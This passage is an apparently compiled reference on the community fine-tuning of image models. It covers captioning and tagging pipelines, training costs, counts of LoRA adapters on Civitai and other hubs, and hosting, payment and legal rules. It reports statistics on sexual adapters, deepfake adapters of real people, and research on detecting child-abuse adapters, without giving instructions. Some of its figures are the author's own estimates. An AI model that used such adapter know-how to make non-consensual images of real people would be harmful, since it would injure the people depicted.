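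Danbooru's vocabulary has spread well beyond anime. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) examined the training text stored in the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, and identified the text's style for about 11,000 of them. Of these, more than 70% matched Danbooru's vocabulary, while 14% matched the style of CLIP Interrogator, a tool that writes sentences. Even among models of real people, 42.6% contained Danbooru tags.

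Danbooru has many tags for sexual content and relatively few for nature or art history. About half of the models with readable training text had at least one tag from Danbooru's sexual category, and about 5.6% had tags that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Wagner and Cetinic argue that automatic taggers carry the norms of a niche community into other people's models. The vocabulary evidence supports this. The sexual tags are harder to interpret, because a pornographic adapter would have sexual captions under any labelling system, and some trainers copy tags straight from Danbooru without using a tagger.

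### JoyCaption and its repairs

fpgaminer, who also made the tagger JoyTag, built JoyCaption to write sentences. *Model Card for Llama JoyCaption Beta One* describes it as a free, open and uncensored captioning model. The May 2025 version on Hugging Face has eight billion weights. It is meant to replace two older options. In a copy of the card hosted by FriendliAI, fpgaminer calls ChatGPT expensive and heavily censored, and CogVLM weaker and "abysmal" on anything not safe for work.

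bigASP v2 used an early version with some bad habits. It sometimes got stuck repeating itself, padded its captions with phrases like "this image is a", and often misjudged whether a picture had a watermark. Correcting 6.7 million captions by hand was out of the question. fpgaminer edited between 400 and 800 examples for each of three tasks and trained three rank-16 LoRA adapters for the language model Llama 3.1 to do the rest. They cleaned up the wording, corrected the mentions of watermarks with the help of a separate detector, and added the picture's source where it was known.

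The watermark step matters because a model trained on captions that omit visible watermarks learns to add watermarks unasked. Pony V6 similarly sometimes adds fake signatures, which are hard to remove even by naming them in the negative prompt, the list of things the picture should not contain.

The editing models made mistakes of their own in perhaps one caption in 1,000. Over three passes, that would damage only about 20,000 of the 6.7 million captions. Errors can also pass from tags into captions. For V7, an automatic tagger ran first and passed its tags to the captioning model as hints about names and places. Correct tags help, but a wrong character name can end up in a fluent caption that looks more reliable than a tag.

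### Ten million captions by hand and by machine

The following example compares the cost of describing 10 million pictures by hand and by machine. It rests on these assumptions:

- A caption has 127 words, like the one for the pony in the wedding dress. Typing it at 40 words a minute takes 190 seconds, and looking at the picture takes another 30.
- A person who tags pictures adds 32 tags at three seconds each.
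- JoyCaption takes 8 seconds per picture on an RTX 3090, the middle of the range in *JoyCaption Batch WebUI*. The same page calls JoyTag "near-instant", which the table counts as a tenth of a second.
- People cost $15 an hour and a 24 GB card costs $0.50 an hour.

Processing many captions at once saves time. Standard software would have taken seven days for each of the three editing models, but fpgaminer processed the dataset in 30 hours with vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently. The last row assumes the same 5.6-fold speedup for JoyCaption.

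| Method | Seconds per picture | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags by hand | 96 | 267,000 | $4 million |
| Captions by hand | 220 | 611,000 | $9.2 million |
| JoyTag | 0.1 | 278 | $140 |
| JoyCaption, one at a time | 8 | 22,200 | $11,100 |
| JoyCaption, many at once | 1.4 | 3,970 | $2,000 |

Writing the captions by hand would take one person about 300 years of full-time work. Software can write them for $2,000 to $11,100, so the choice of software matters more to a hobbyist's budget than the choice of graphics card. Paying a person to spend ten seconds checking each of 100,000 captions, 1% of the total, would cost about $4,200, about twice the lower software figure.

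V7's captioning model was five times as large as JoyCaption. If cost scales with model size, 10 million captions would cost $10,000 to $55,000. A 150-million-sample fine-tune of SDXL costs about $14,400 by the earlier estimate, so AstraliteHeart's comparison of captioning with training looks reasonable. Writing three captions of that length per picture would triple the captioning cost.

Captioning is easier than training to run on cheap hardware. Each image is a separate job, so the GPUs don't have to exchange gradients or read the images in random order. *The Gory Details of Finetuning SDXL and Wasting $16k* mentions that a $1-an-hour host captioned bigASP v2.5's dataset without trouble, but training the model there never worked.

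### Whose taste becomes the default

The ranking follows the author's "personal preferences", according to the V6 model card. The author, AstraliteHeart, trained one model on those preferences and used it to label every picture. PurpleSmartAI's Discord bot automatically added the top score tag to users' prompts, so even people who had never heard of score tags got pictures to AstraliteHeart's taste.

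The guide to V6 prompts reports some evidence that the score tags pull pictures towards Western cartoon styles, and suggests excluding "source_cartoon", "source_furry" and "source_pony" to get anime. It also suggests that people who train anime adapters put "score_9" in all their captions, so that the tag comes to stand for the new style. The evidence comes from users' impressions, but one would expect this effect if the top-rated pictures were more often Western in style.

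AstraliteHeart thinks CLIP is one of the main causes of the odd contrast and plastic-looking shading in early AI pictures, because its measure of a good picture differs from most people's. fpgaminer tried to limit this kind of bias by judging each picture within its own style, so that a colour photograph wouldn't score higher than a black-and-white one merely for having colour.

Illustrious relies on users' votes instead. Park and colleagues turned Danbooru's scores into quality tags, with "masterpiece" for roughly the top 8% of pictures and "worst quality" for the bottom 8%. "Masterpiece" in an Illustrious prompt therefore means something close to "what Danbooru's users liked". They compared scores within a moving range, since typical scores changed over time and differed between safe and explicit pictures. This deals with two of AstraliteHeart's objections to votes, but a popular character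 still has an advantage over an obscure one.

Trainers also choose the mixture of pictures. Volunteers rated about three quarters of the images in *Danbooru2021* as safe, 15% as questionable and 10% as explicit. The model cards for Pony V6 and V7 list roughly equal numbers of each, so explicit pictures are about three times as common in Pony's training data as in *Danbooru2021*. AstraliteHeart has also put the safe share of V6's data at over half, perhaps by a looser definition.

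Such choices could affect what a model draws when the prompt specifies almost nothing. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded checkpoints on Civitai with the single words "woman" and "man". The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. This contrast was stronger than in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, from which most of the ten were derived. Each model generated one image per word, so the test can't separate the effect of the tags from that of the training images.

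AstraliteHeart has since published V7's rating model, so people who train adapters can label their pictures with the same scores. Their adapters will then also reflect AstraliteHeart's judgement, even of pictures AstraliteHeart has never seen.

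## Counts of adapters and full models on sharing sites

Thousands of people have published adapters for a few base models. Several of the most popular bases, including Pony and Illustrious, are themselves full fine-tunes. The evidence comes mainly from researchers who copied the public records of model hubs such as Civitai and Hugging Face. Their counts run to hundreds of thousands of models, but each covers only particular sites and dates, and none includes unpublished models.

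### Twenty-two adapters for every checkpoint

Wagner and Cetinic counted 232,164 items published on Civitai between November 2022 and January 2025, of which 94.04% were adapters and 4.28% were checkpoints. The set they analysed contains 221,304 adapters and 9,948 checkpoints, or about 22 adapters for every checkpoint.

In their count, "adapter" has a broader meaning than in the rest of this reference and includes textual inversions, tiny files that add a new "word" to the text encoder without changing the image network. About ten of the site's 30 most downloaded adapters are textual inversions, and people mostly use them in the negative prompt to avoid faults such as malformed hands.

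LoRA adapters still make up most of the total. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected 242,889 LoRA files from Civitai for *ImageGem*, using data from September 2023 to January 2025. That is more than Wagner and Cetinic's count of all adapter types over a longer period, probably because Guo and colleagues counted each version of a model separately.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found a similar ratio on eight hubs among models that offer something the hubs' rules prohibit or restrict. They searched with 99 keywords taken from those rules and used a language model to sort the results. By the end of May 2026, they had found 22,806 LoRA adapters and 1,141 checkpoints, or 20 to one. Three quarters of these models produce sexual or nude pictures, and more than a third copy protected characters or other intellectual property.

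Civitai supplied 45% of the eight-hub sample, which weakens the agreement between the two ratios as evidence. LoRA adapters made up 98% of the sampled models from TensorArt but only 63% of those from Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues also counted each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, as a separate entry. At least 9,760 of their entries are such copies.

### Most adapters have a low rank

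In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute look for ways to recognise, without generating any pictures, adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material. As background, they collected 63,288 image adapters of all kinds from one large, unnamed hub and read the rank from the weight files of 91.5% of them.

| Rank | Share of adapters |
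|---|---|
| 8 or less | 25.6% |
| 16 | 47.4% |
| 32 | 14.8% |
| 64 or 128 | 6.9% |
| Any other rank | 5.3% |

Nearly half of the adapters have rank 16, which is also the default for FLUX.1 in Civitai's trainer, so many people may be leaving the setting unchanged. Only 1.7% have rank 128. Park and colleagues used that rank to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on FLUX.1, so their results are for an adapter with eight times as many weights as the usual one.

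The choice of layers matches the experimental results more closely. Only 13.1% of the adapters change the attention layers alone, which gave clearly worse likenesses in Yeh and colleagues' tests. Another 64.2% change both the attention layers and the feedforward or projection layers.

### Trained and merged checkpoints

The number of checkpoints is a poor guide to the number of full fine-tunes, because it includes merges made without further training. Wagner and Cetinic don't separate merges from full fine-tunes in their total of 9,948 checkpoints.

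Wang and colleagues identified how 23,163 of the models in their sample were made, counting every LoRA adapter as trained. Of these, 22,806 were adapters and 357 were checkpoints. Among the checkpoints, 146 were trained and 211 were merges, so merges make up almost 60% of the checkpoints whose origin is known. The origin of another 784 checkpoints is unknown.

Cost is another reason to think that few checkpoints come from large training runs. If each of Civitai's 9,948 checkpoints had cost as much as bigASP v2, at $3,600, their makers would have spent about $36 million. Thousands of short full fine-tunes are possible, however, because they are much cheaper. Yandex's run on SDXL took 80 GPU-hours, or about $260 at bigASP's rate.

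### The bases people build on

Three of the samples also list the base model each adapter needs. In the table, the middle column includes checkpoints as well as adapters, and the percentages in the last two columns exclude models whose base is unknown. For Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, the first and last columns cover only version 1.5.

| Base | Guo and colleagues: Civitai, to January 2025 | Wang and colleagues: eight hubs, to May 2026 | Africa and colleagues: one hub, 2026 |
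|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 | 41% | 22% | 4% |
| SDXL and its fine-tunes | 43% | 64% | 19% |
| – Pony alone | 31% | 22% | – |
| – Illustrious alone | – | 36% | – |
| FLUX | 9% | 9% | 69% |

Models in each sample are concentrated in a few families, but the largest family differs between samples. FLUX accounts for 9% of the models in two samples and 69% in the third, most likely because of which hub each sample came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and also found that FLUX.1 [dev] had more recorded descendants than any other model, including language models.

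The totals also favor older bases, because they include everything still on a site, even for bases people no longer train on. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has been accumulating adapters since 2022. Illustrious only came out in 2024, but it led the eight-hub sample by May 2026. The newer Z-Image had 830 models in that sample, Qwen-Image had 148 and FLUX.2 had 116.

### Fine-tunes that became bases

Adapter makers now prefer Pony and Illustrious, two fine-tunes of SDXL, to SDXL. In the eight-hub sample, 12,905 models build on these two or on NoobAI, a related fine-tune, while 1,341 build on SDXL directly.

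The keyword search favours sexual content and well-known characters, which these fine-tunes produce well. But Guo and colleagues didn't select models by content, and Pony still had more than twice as many adapters as SDXL in their data. Pony's 31% share is about 75,000 adapters, whose makers all started from a network already trained on AstraliteHeart's ratings of picture quality.

Few of these people could have paid for such a base themselves, so one developer's large bill supports thousands of small ones.

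An expensive fine-tune may still have few models built on it. Chroma probably cost at least five times as much as the whole Illustrious series, but only 39 models in the eight-hub sample use it as a base. That count doesn't measure Chroma's popularity, because Chroma came out later than Illustrious and people can use a checkpoint without training anything on it.

Adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants, so Laufer and colleagues left them out of their analysis of how traits pass down the generations. Their family trees also lack a link wherever someone uploaded a model without naming its parent. Across all kinds of model, a parent's description page is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of the descendants' pages contain phrases showing that software wrote them.

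### The people who make them

Guo and colleagues found 57,245 Civitai users who had posted at least one picture, and a third of them (19,003) had also uploaded a LoRA adapter. These uploaders averaged 12 adapters each, excluding the most prolific one. The data don't include people who only browse or download, so the share of all visitors who upload adapters must be lower. The eight-hub sample has 7,372 makers, 14 of whom have more than 100 models each. Someone with accounts on two hubs may appear twice.

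For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make image models out of personal interest. Site records don't show who these people are or why they do it. Eight of them studied or worked in computing or engineering, and six were graphic or interface designers. The rest included a hair designer whose model draws Afro hair textures and a physiotherapist who makes educational pictures. Fifteen of the 19 were men, and seven made models of anime characters or their clothes.

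The makers wanted credit for what they had added to someone else's base model, and legal ownership of the result. Several of the sites' tools for tracing a model's origin also helped them build a reputation. Their sense of what was acceptable came more from other makers than from the sites' written policies.

For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, some of whom train their own adapters. Many had a background in computing, while others came from the arts or the sex industry. Some wanted pictures for a niche interest that existing material didn't serve. Others enjoyed the technical challenge, hoped to earn money or liked belonging to a group where they could talk openly and learn from skilled members. A few started because they became curious when a commercial image generator refused a request.

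Both groups of interviewers chose people who did a particular kind of work, and both samples are too small to estimate percentages for makers in general. Kang and colleagues, for example, recruited only people who had started from personal interest, so their interviews can't show how many makers do this as a business.

### Models of real people

People often use adapters to imitate a particular living person. Hawkins and colleagues collected all 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024. The makers had tagged 80% of these as LoRA. Together, the 34,439 models had almost 15 million downloads.

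Wagner and Cetinic used a different method and found nearly the same number. They counted 33,804 adapters that Civitai's records marked as depicting a real person, or 15.27% of all adapters. To identify the people depicted, they gave each adapter's file name and tags to three language models and kept the answers on which the models agreed. This yielded 8,243 different people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and pornography performers were the second largest among women.

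Some of the people these models depict are hardly celebrities. Hawkins and colleagues found more than 1,000 models with tags that referred to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

Of the 2,804 people who uploaded these models, 1,397 shared only one. The other 1,407 shared 96% of the total, an average of 23 each, and one of them shared 975.

Hawkins and colleagues then examined a separate sample by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names and dropped those with few downloads. On Civitai, they kept only LoRA adapters. Of the 15,349 remaining models, 2,083 imitated an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women, judging by their names. The table shows how the share of such models varied by base model and site.

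| Base | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| FLUX | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The monthly number of new "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when FLUX.1 came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. FLUX.1's better likenesses are a plausible cause, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Selecting models by name also misses many of them, because makers often name an adapter after the person and don't mention the base model.

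These figures cover Civitai before it banned models of real people in 2025. The ban did not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

### Adapters that never reach a hub

People train far more adapters than they publish. Runpod, a cloud company that rents Civitai some of its training hardware, quotes a Civitai engineer as saying that the site trained 868,069 LoRA adapters on Runpod in one month. Over its first 26 months, Civitai gained an average of about 8,500 published adapters a month, roughly 1% of the number the engineer gave.

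Runpod gives no date, and publication had probably sped up by then, so the true share could be higher. Runpod also doesn't make clear what it counts as one adapter, but it mentions three preview pictures for each. Civitai's trainer normally saves ten versions per run and can make previews for each version, so 868,069 might be the number of saved versions, from about 87,000 runs.

Runpod reports that Civitai uses more than 500 GPUs at once, which would be enough for either reading. If 500 GPUs ran nonstop for 30 days, they would provide 360,000 GPU-hours, or 25 minutes for each of the 868,069 adapters, which is enough for a typical complete run. Even the lower figure of 87,000 runs would be about ten times the average number of adapters published each month.

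The figure counts adapters rather than people, so it doesn't support the claim by Runpod's chief executive, Zhen Lu, in *Make the model yours* that "hundreds of thousands of people" now customise models. Someone who needs five attempts to get an adapter right is counted five times. Runpod also sells the computing, so it benefits from a high estimate.

Most of the unpublished adapters are probably failed attempts or models for private use. Others circulate where researchers can't easily count them. Kang and colleagues interviewed 19 makers, 12 of whom shared models in private groups on the chat service Discord. Six of those 12 shared their models nowhere else.

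### Downloads, use and income

Half of the models in Wagner and Cetinic's data have the tag "character", but none of the 30 most downloaded adapters is for a single named character. The top adapters are mainly general aids (such as ones that add detail), styles and sexual themes. The most popular, a textual inversion for the negative prompt, had 594,253 downloads. There are many character adapters because each serves only the fans of one character.

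At least 21 of the 30 entries on Wagner and Cetinic's list work with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was already more than two years old when they made the list. This is partly because sites count cumulative downloads, which never fall, even if people later delete the file.

Download counts can also leave out much of a model's use. Civitai generates pictures on its own servers, so people can try a model there without downloading it. On TensorArt, the models in the eight-hub sample averaged fewer than three downloads but about 30 "likes". People must have used many of these models on the site or liked them for their sample pictures alone.

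Posted pictures are a closer measure of use, but most pictures never appear in public. *Civiverse* (2024) acknowledges that its dataset of prompts and pictures from Civitai contains only what users chose to post. By late June 2024, users were posting more than 120,000 pictures a day, or about 3.6 million a month. Runpod says Civitai generates 50 million a month. The two figures may come from different years, but they suggest that users post fewer than one picture in ten. Neither figure includes pictures that people make and keep on their own computers.

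In Guo and colleagues' data, 35% of the posted pictures came from people who had uploaded a LoRA adapter and wanted to show what it could do.

There is even less information about what makers earn. The 34,439 "Celebrity" models had received tips of almost 1.5 million Buzz, which Hawkins and colleagues value at about $1,500. That is about four cents per model, less than a tenth of the price of training one SDXL adapter on the site. Users also pay for commissions, like those Ghosh and colleagues collected, and some makers sell their work on other sites. In the eight-hub sample, one group with 668 models advertised 914 completed commissions, but the researchers give no prices.

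## Who decides what can be changed: licences, hosting rules and law

Almost anyone can afford to train an adapter, but they also need a base model that its developer has agreed to publish. Anyone who wants an audience needs a hub that will host the file, and the hub needs a company that will process its customers' payments. Developers, hubs and payment processors can each refuse, and several have done so since 2025.

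### Licences and the choice of a base model

AstraliteHeart considered several base models for Pony V7 and picked AuraFlow. *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow* cites AuraFlow's ability to follow prompts well and its Apache 2 licence, which mattered because AstraliteHeart wanted to make money from Pony V7. Apache 2 lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed work, as long as they keep the original notices.

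Black Forest Labs had released only one version of FLUX.1 on those terms, the fast one named schnell. It is a distilled model, trained to imitate a slower model in fewer steps. AstraliteHeart knew of no fine-tune as large as Pony on a distilled model and kept FLUX as a backup. Stable Diffusion 3's licence had improved slightly, but AstraliteHeart thought the model was weak.

lodestones later took the route that AstraliteHeart had avoided and built Chroma on schnell, so a large fine-tune of a distilled model is possible, at least with a generous donor. It is hard to say what the licence cost Pony V7. AstraliteHeart sees the same fault in V7 and Chroma, that single words can force a style, so a FLUX base might not have cured it.

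Anima, the two-billion-parameter anime model, has stricter terms. CircleStone Labs and Comfy Org built it on an NVIDIA model, so two licences apply, NVIDIA's and a non-commercial one from CircleStone, according to cencenccb's *Anima 1.0 Base (SD.Next Diffusers Conversion)*. The non-commercial restriction covers the weights but not the pictures. An illustrator can sell pictures made with Anima, but a company that wants to sell access to the model would presumably need separate permission. The enthusiasts who extended Anima to 2.9 billion parameters started from weights under both licences.

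Developers also decide which stage of a model to publish. Anima's Base version has had no final polishing and has a plain default style, which makes it a good starting point for adapters, and cencenccb recommends training them on it. If the developers had published only a polished version, every adapter maker would have had to counteract its built-in style.

Licences mainly restrain companies and people who want to earn money openly. They have little effect on someone who has already downloaded the weights and trains at home, because the file works whether or not that person follows the licence.

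### Putting back what a developer left out

A developer can limit a model more effectively by leaving things out of its training data, which can be expensive to undo. In the Chroma fine-tune, lodestones tried to restore the anatomy missing from FLUX.1 and also changed much else about the model.

Narrower fixes came sooner and cost far less. FLUX.1 came out in August 2024, and by the end of the year Hawkins and colleagues had found 208 FLUX models on Civitai and Hugging Face whose names indicated sexual content. All 164 of those on Civitai were LoRA adapters. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so the count doesn't show how well the models worked.

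Users have also worked around a fine-tuner's own omission. AstraliteHeart removed artists' names from Pony's training text so that users couldn't ask for a particular artist's style. Users then trained adapters for the missing styles, and *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow* treats the popularity of those adapters as proof that Pony gave people too little control over style.

For V7, AstraliteHeart planned a compromise. A network trained to tell artists' styles apart would sort the pictures into groups, and each group would get an anonymous label such as "anime_42". Most artists with more than a few dozen works had more than two main styles, so the groups would not match individual artists exactly. AstraliteHeart still had to check that no group came too close to one person's work. The blocklist of artists' names also removed some characters' names, which the software had mistaken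 for artists' names.

Anima's developers, by contrast, kept artists' names as tags. A user types the name with an @ sign in front, and without the sign the tag has very little effect. Neither fine-tuning team needed the artists' agreement for its decision.

I think Pony's omission still has some effect. Copying a style takes one word in the prompt with Anima, but Pony users have to find an adapter for that artist or collect the artist's pictures and train one. Training takes an evening and costs a few dollars for each artist, which will deter casual users but hardly anyone else.

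### What hubs prohibit and what they host

Wang and colleagues compared the rules of seven hubs, and all seven restrict models of real people and models that infringe intellectual property. An eighth site, CivArchive, publishes no content rules. It lists models and links to files on other sites.

These rules do not reliably predict what people can find. In the same study, 9,065 entries offered protected characters or other intellectual property. Some makers even put forbidden words in their own models' descriptions so that a strict hub will reject any copy that someone else tries to upload.

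Small differences in the wording of hosting rules can change what people may upload. When Hawkins and colleagues read the rules in late 2024, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. The site still hosted almost 200 models of identifiable people, which suggests that Hugging Face acted mainly on complaints. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly prohibit models of them. Someone could upload an adapter of an actress with non-suggestive sample pictures and stay within the rules, whatever downloaders did with it.

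Civitai enforced its rule on children more strictly. The researchers found no models there for photorealistic pictures of minors, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, so it was able to screen uploads. Across all eight hubs in 2026, however, Wang and colleagues classed 1,105 entries as offering depictions of minors in sexual contexts. Their category isn't limited to photorealistic pictures, which may explain part of the difference.

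### Payment companies and Civitai's new rules

In April 2025, Civitai banned content showing incest, self-harm and several fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the change to pressure from payment companies. Civitai also stopped people from earning money on content that depicts real people, and made that content harder to find.

This did not satisfy the card processor. The next month Civitai announced that it would pause card payments from 23 May, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. Users could no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships.

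On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site would remove all models and images of real people, including harmless pictures of public figures. Civitai said the removal was a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies, with a deadline that same week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

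Civitai's need to accept card payments probably mattered more than the laws. Its new rule covers even a fully clothed portrait of a politician, which the laws on intimate images don't cover. The short deadline also came from the payment talks. Civitai had let models of real people accumulate for two and a half years, but dropped them within days of losing its card processor.

Other hubs came under the same pressure. In July 2025 Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Removed models often stayed available elsewhere. Users uploaded more than 5,000 of Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. CivArchive still gave access to many others in 2026.

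Civitai survived. Toolradar's price guide listed its paid memberships in November 2026, so it had found some way to take money again.

Payment companies can influence only businesses that charge customers, not someone who trains on a home computer and shares files privately. But hosted training is the easiest way to make an adapter without a suitable graphics card, so losing it would first exclude the people with the least equipment.

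### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the person or company that puts it on the European market. A provider must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

Someone who modifies another developer's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, to decide who does:

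1. A model that generates text, or makes pictures or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations.
2. Someone who modifies such a model normally becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute.
3. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the line is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². For the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", it is a third of 10²⁵ instead.

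The guidelines give a formula for estimating compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of graphics cards, L the training time in seconds, H each card's peak speed and U the share of that speed it reached. One example is an image diffusion model trained for 200,000 hours on A100 cards. At a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% use, the training took about 10²³ operations.

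The same method works for the fine-tunes described earlier. The table assumes H100 cards running at 50% of their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, as in another of the guidelines' examples. For the adapter, it assumes six operations per weight per token and 2,000 pictures of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The six-operation figure slightly overstates the work because LoRA skips part of the backward pass.

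| Training | H100-hours | Operations | Share of the 3.3 × 10²² line |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FLUX.1 adapter | – | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.002% |
| bigASP v2.5, final run | 4,444 | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 24% |
| Illustrious, four versions together | about 15,600 | 2.8 × 10²² | 83% |
| Chroma, all reported hours | 105,000 | 1.9 × 10²³ | 560% |

No ordinary adapter comes anywhere near the line. It would take about 50,000 such runs to reach it.

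bigASP is below the fallback line, but the fallback applies only when nobody can estimate the original model's compute. For SDXL, a partial estimate is possible. Podell and colleagues trained it for 600,000 steps at 256 × 256 pixels and 200,000 steps at 512 × 512, with 2,048 pictures per step, before a final stage at full size. If the work is proportional to the number of pixels, the two smaller stages equal about 179 million full-size pictures. bigASP v2.5 processed 150 million. It therefore used more than a third of SDXL's compute unless SDXL's final stage covered at least 271 million pictures.

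That still probably doesn't make fpgaminer a provider, because SDXL itself seems too small to count as a general-purpose model. SDXL's first two training stages would take about 5,300 H100-hours at bigASP's speed, while reaching the threshold of 10²³ operations would take about 56,000. That threshold is only indicative, and a smaller model can count in exceptional cases if it is general enough.

Chroma is the most likely of these fine-tunes to cross the threshold. It exceeds the fallback threshold if its cards averaged more than 9% of their peak speed over all 105,000 hours. But those hours probably cover several models, and each might fall below the threshold separately. The fallback also would not apply if FLUX.1's compute could be estimated. Z-Image, which has half as many weights as FLUX.1, took 314,000 hours on similar cards, and a third of that is 104,700 hours, almost exactly Chroma's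 total. If FLUX.1 needed more compute than Z-Image, as its size suggests, Chroma used less than a third of FLUX.1's compute.

As a provider, lodestones would also have fewer duties than a large company. A modifier's duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. Models under a truly open licence are exempt from the documentation duties, but their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Chroma's Apache 2 licence should qualify for this exemption, but Anima's would not, because the European Commission lists non-commercial restrictions among the terms that disqualify a licence.

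The AI Act defines putting a model on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supplier charges for it. A hobbyist who gives a model away may fall outside that definition. Chroma is harder to classify because one of its sponsors offers it on a commercial platform.

In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects that most people who fine-tune models will never become providers. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

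Compute is a reasonable way to find developers who have used a lot of new data. It is almost no help in predicting harm to a particular person, because training an adapter to produce images of a classmate takes about as much computing as training one to produce images of teapots.

### The model, the act or the image

Laws on sexual images deal with that harm more directly and have changed quickly. When Hawkins and colleagues reviewed them in early 2025, the UK prohibited sharing intimate deepfakes but not making them, and the United States had no federal ban.

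The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't prohibit training an adapter to depict a real person or sharing the adapter file.

In England and Wales, sharing an intimate image without consent, whether real or generated, has been an offence under the Sexual Offences Act since 2024. Since February 2026, a person who creates such an image of an adult also commits an offence, even if they never show it to anyone, as does a person who asks someone else to create one. These offences still do not cover the adapter itself.

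The EU's ban also covers the people who supply the software. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

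Suppliers break the ban if they market a system intended to make the banned images, or if they market one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, without reasonable safeguards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that users break it only when they use a system specifically to make such images. The part of the ban that deals with intimate images does not cover cartoonish pictures or pictures of nobody in particular, so it does not apply to most adult anime models.

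The regulation's introduction says that safeguards have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification", and for open image models much depends on how regulators read that phrase. If training an adapter in 15 minutes is not a significant modification, the developer of a base model would have to guard against every adapter that someone might add, and Hawkins and colleagues consider it difficult for developers of open models to prevent deepfakes completely. If the training is significant, the developer has a good defence, and responsibility shifts to the people who make and use the adapter.

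It is also unclear whether an adapter counts as an "AI system", since it can't generate anything by itself. The European Union says a supplier's response to misuse should take account of how the supplier released the system, and mentions open-source releases. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

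Lawmakers have targeted the model file itself only in the case of child sexual abuse imagery. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce such material, with a sentence of up to five years in prison. UK offences often take effect some time after Parliament passes them, so the commencement date needs checking before anyone relies on this one. Enforcing such a law also requires a lawful way to identify these models, and the weight-based method of Africa and colleagues could help.

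The main US federal laws on child abuse imagery cover visual depictions, which they define to include stored data that can be converted into an image. A prosecutor might argue that an adapter fits that definition, but an adapter produces an image only in combination with a base model, a prompt and random noise. Prosecutors have an easier case against someone who trained on real abuse images, because possessing those images is a crime.

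| Law | What it targets | Does it cover an adapter file? |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | publishing an intimate image, and failing to remove it | no |
| UK offences on intimate images | sharing, creating or requesting an image | no |
| UK offence on image generators | making, possessing or supplying the generator | yes, if designed for child abuse imagery |
| EU ban on intimate and child abuse imagery | supplying or using a system | unclear |
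| EU rules on general-purpose models | models above a compute line | not in practice |

### Do cheap adapters spread control widely?

The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Almost anyone can afford to train an adapter.
2. Many people do.
3. Adapters can change the things that people care about in a model.
4. Nobody can stop people from sharing and using them.

Premise 1 holds for anyone with a few dollars and a free evening. Premise 2 also holds, although the most active makers account for a large share of the uploads.

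Premise 3 is true of characters, styles and single concepts. There is much less evidence that it holds for broad changes, such as teaching a model thousands of new characters or a new vocabulary, because the tests of LoRA on very large datasets used language models.

People who make models don't always decide whether those models can be shared publicly. Civitai removed every model of a real person when payment companies required it, and the makers had no say.

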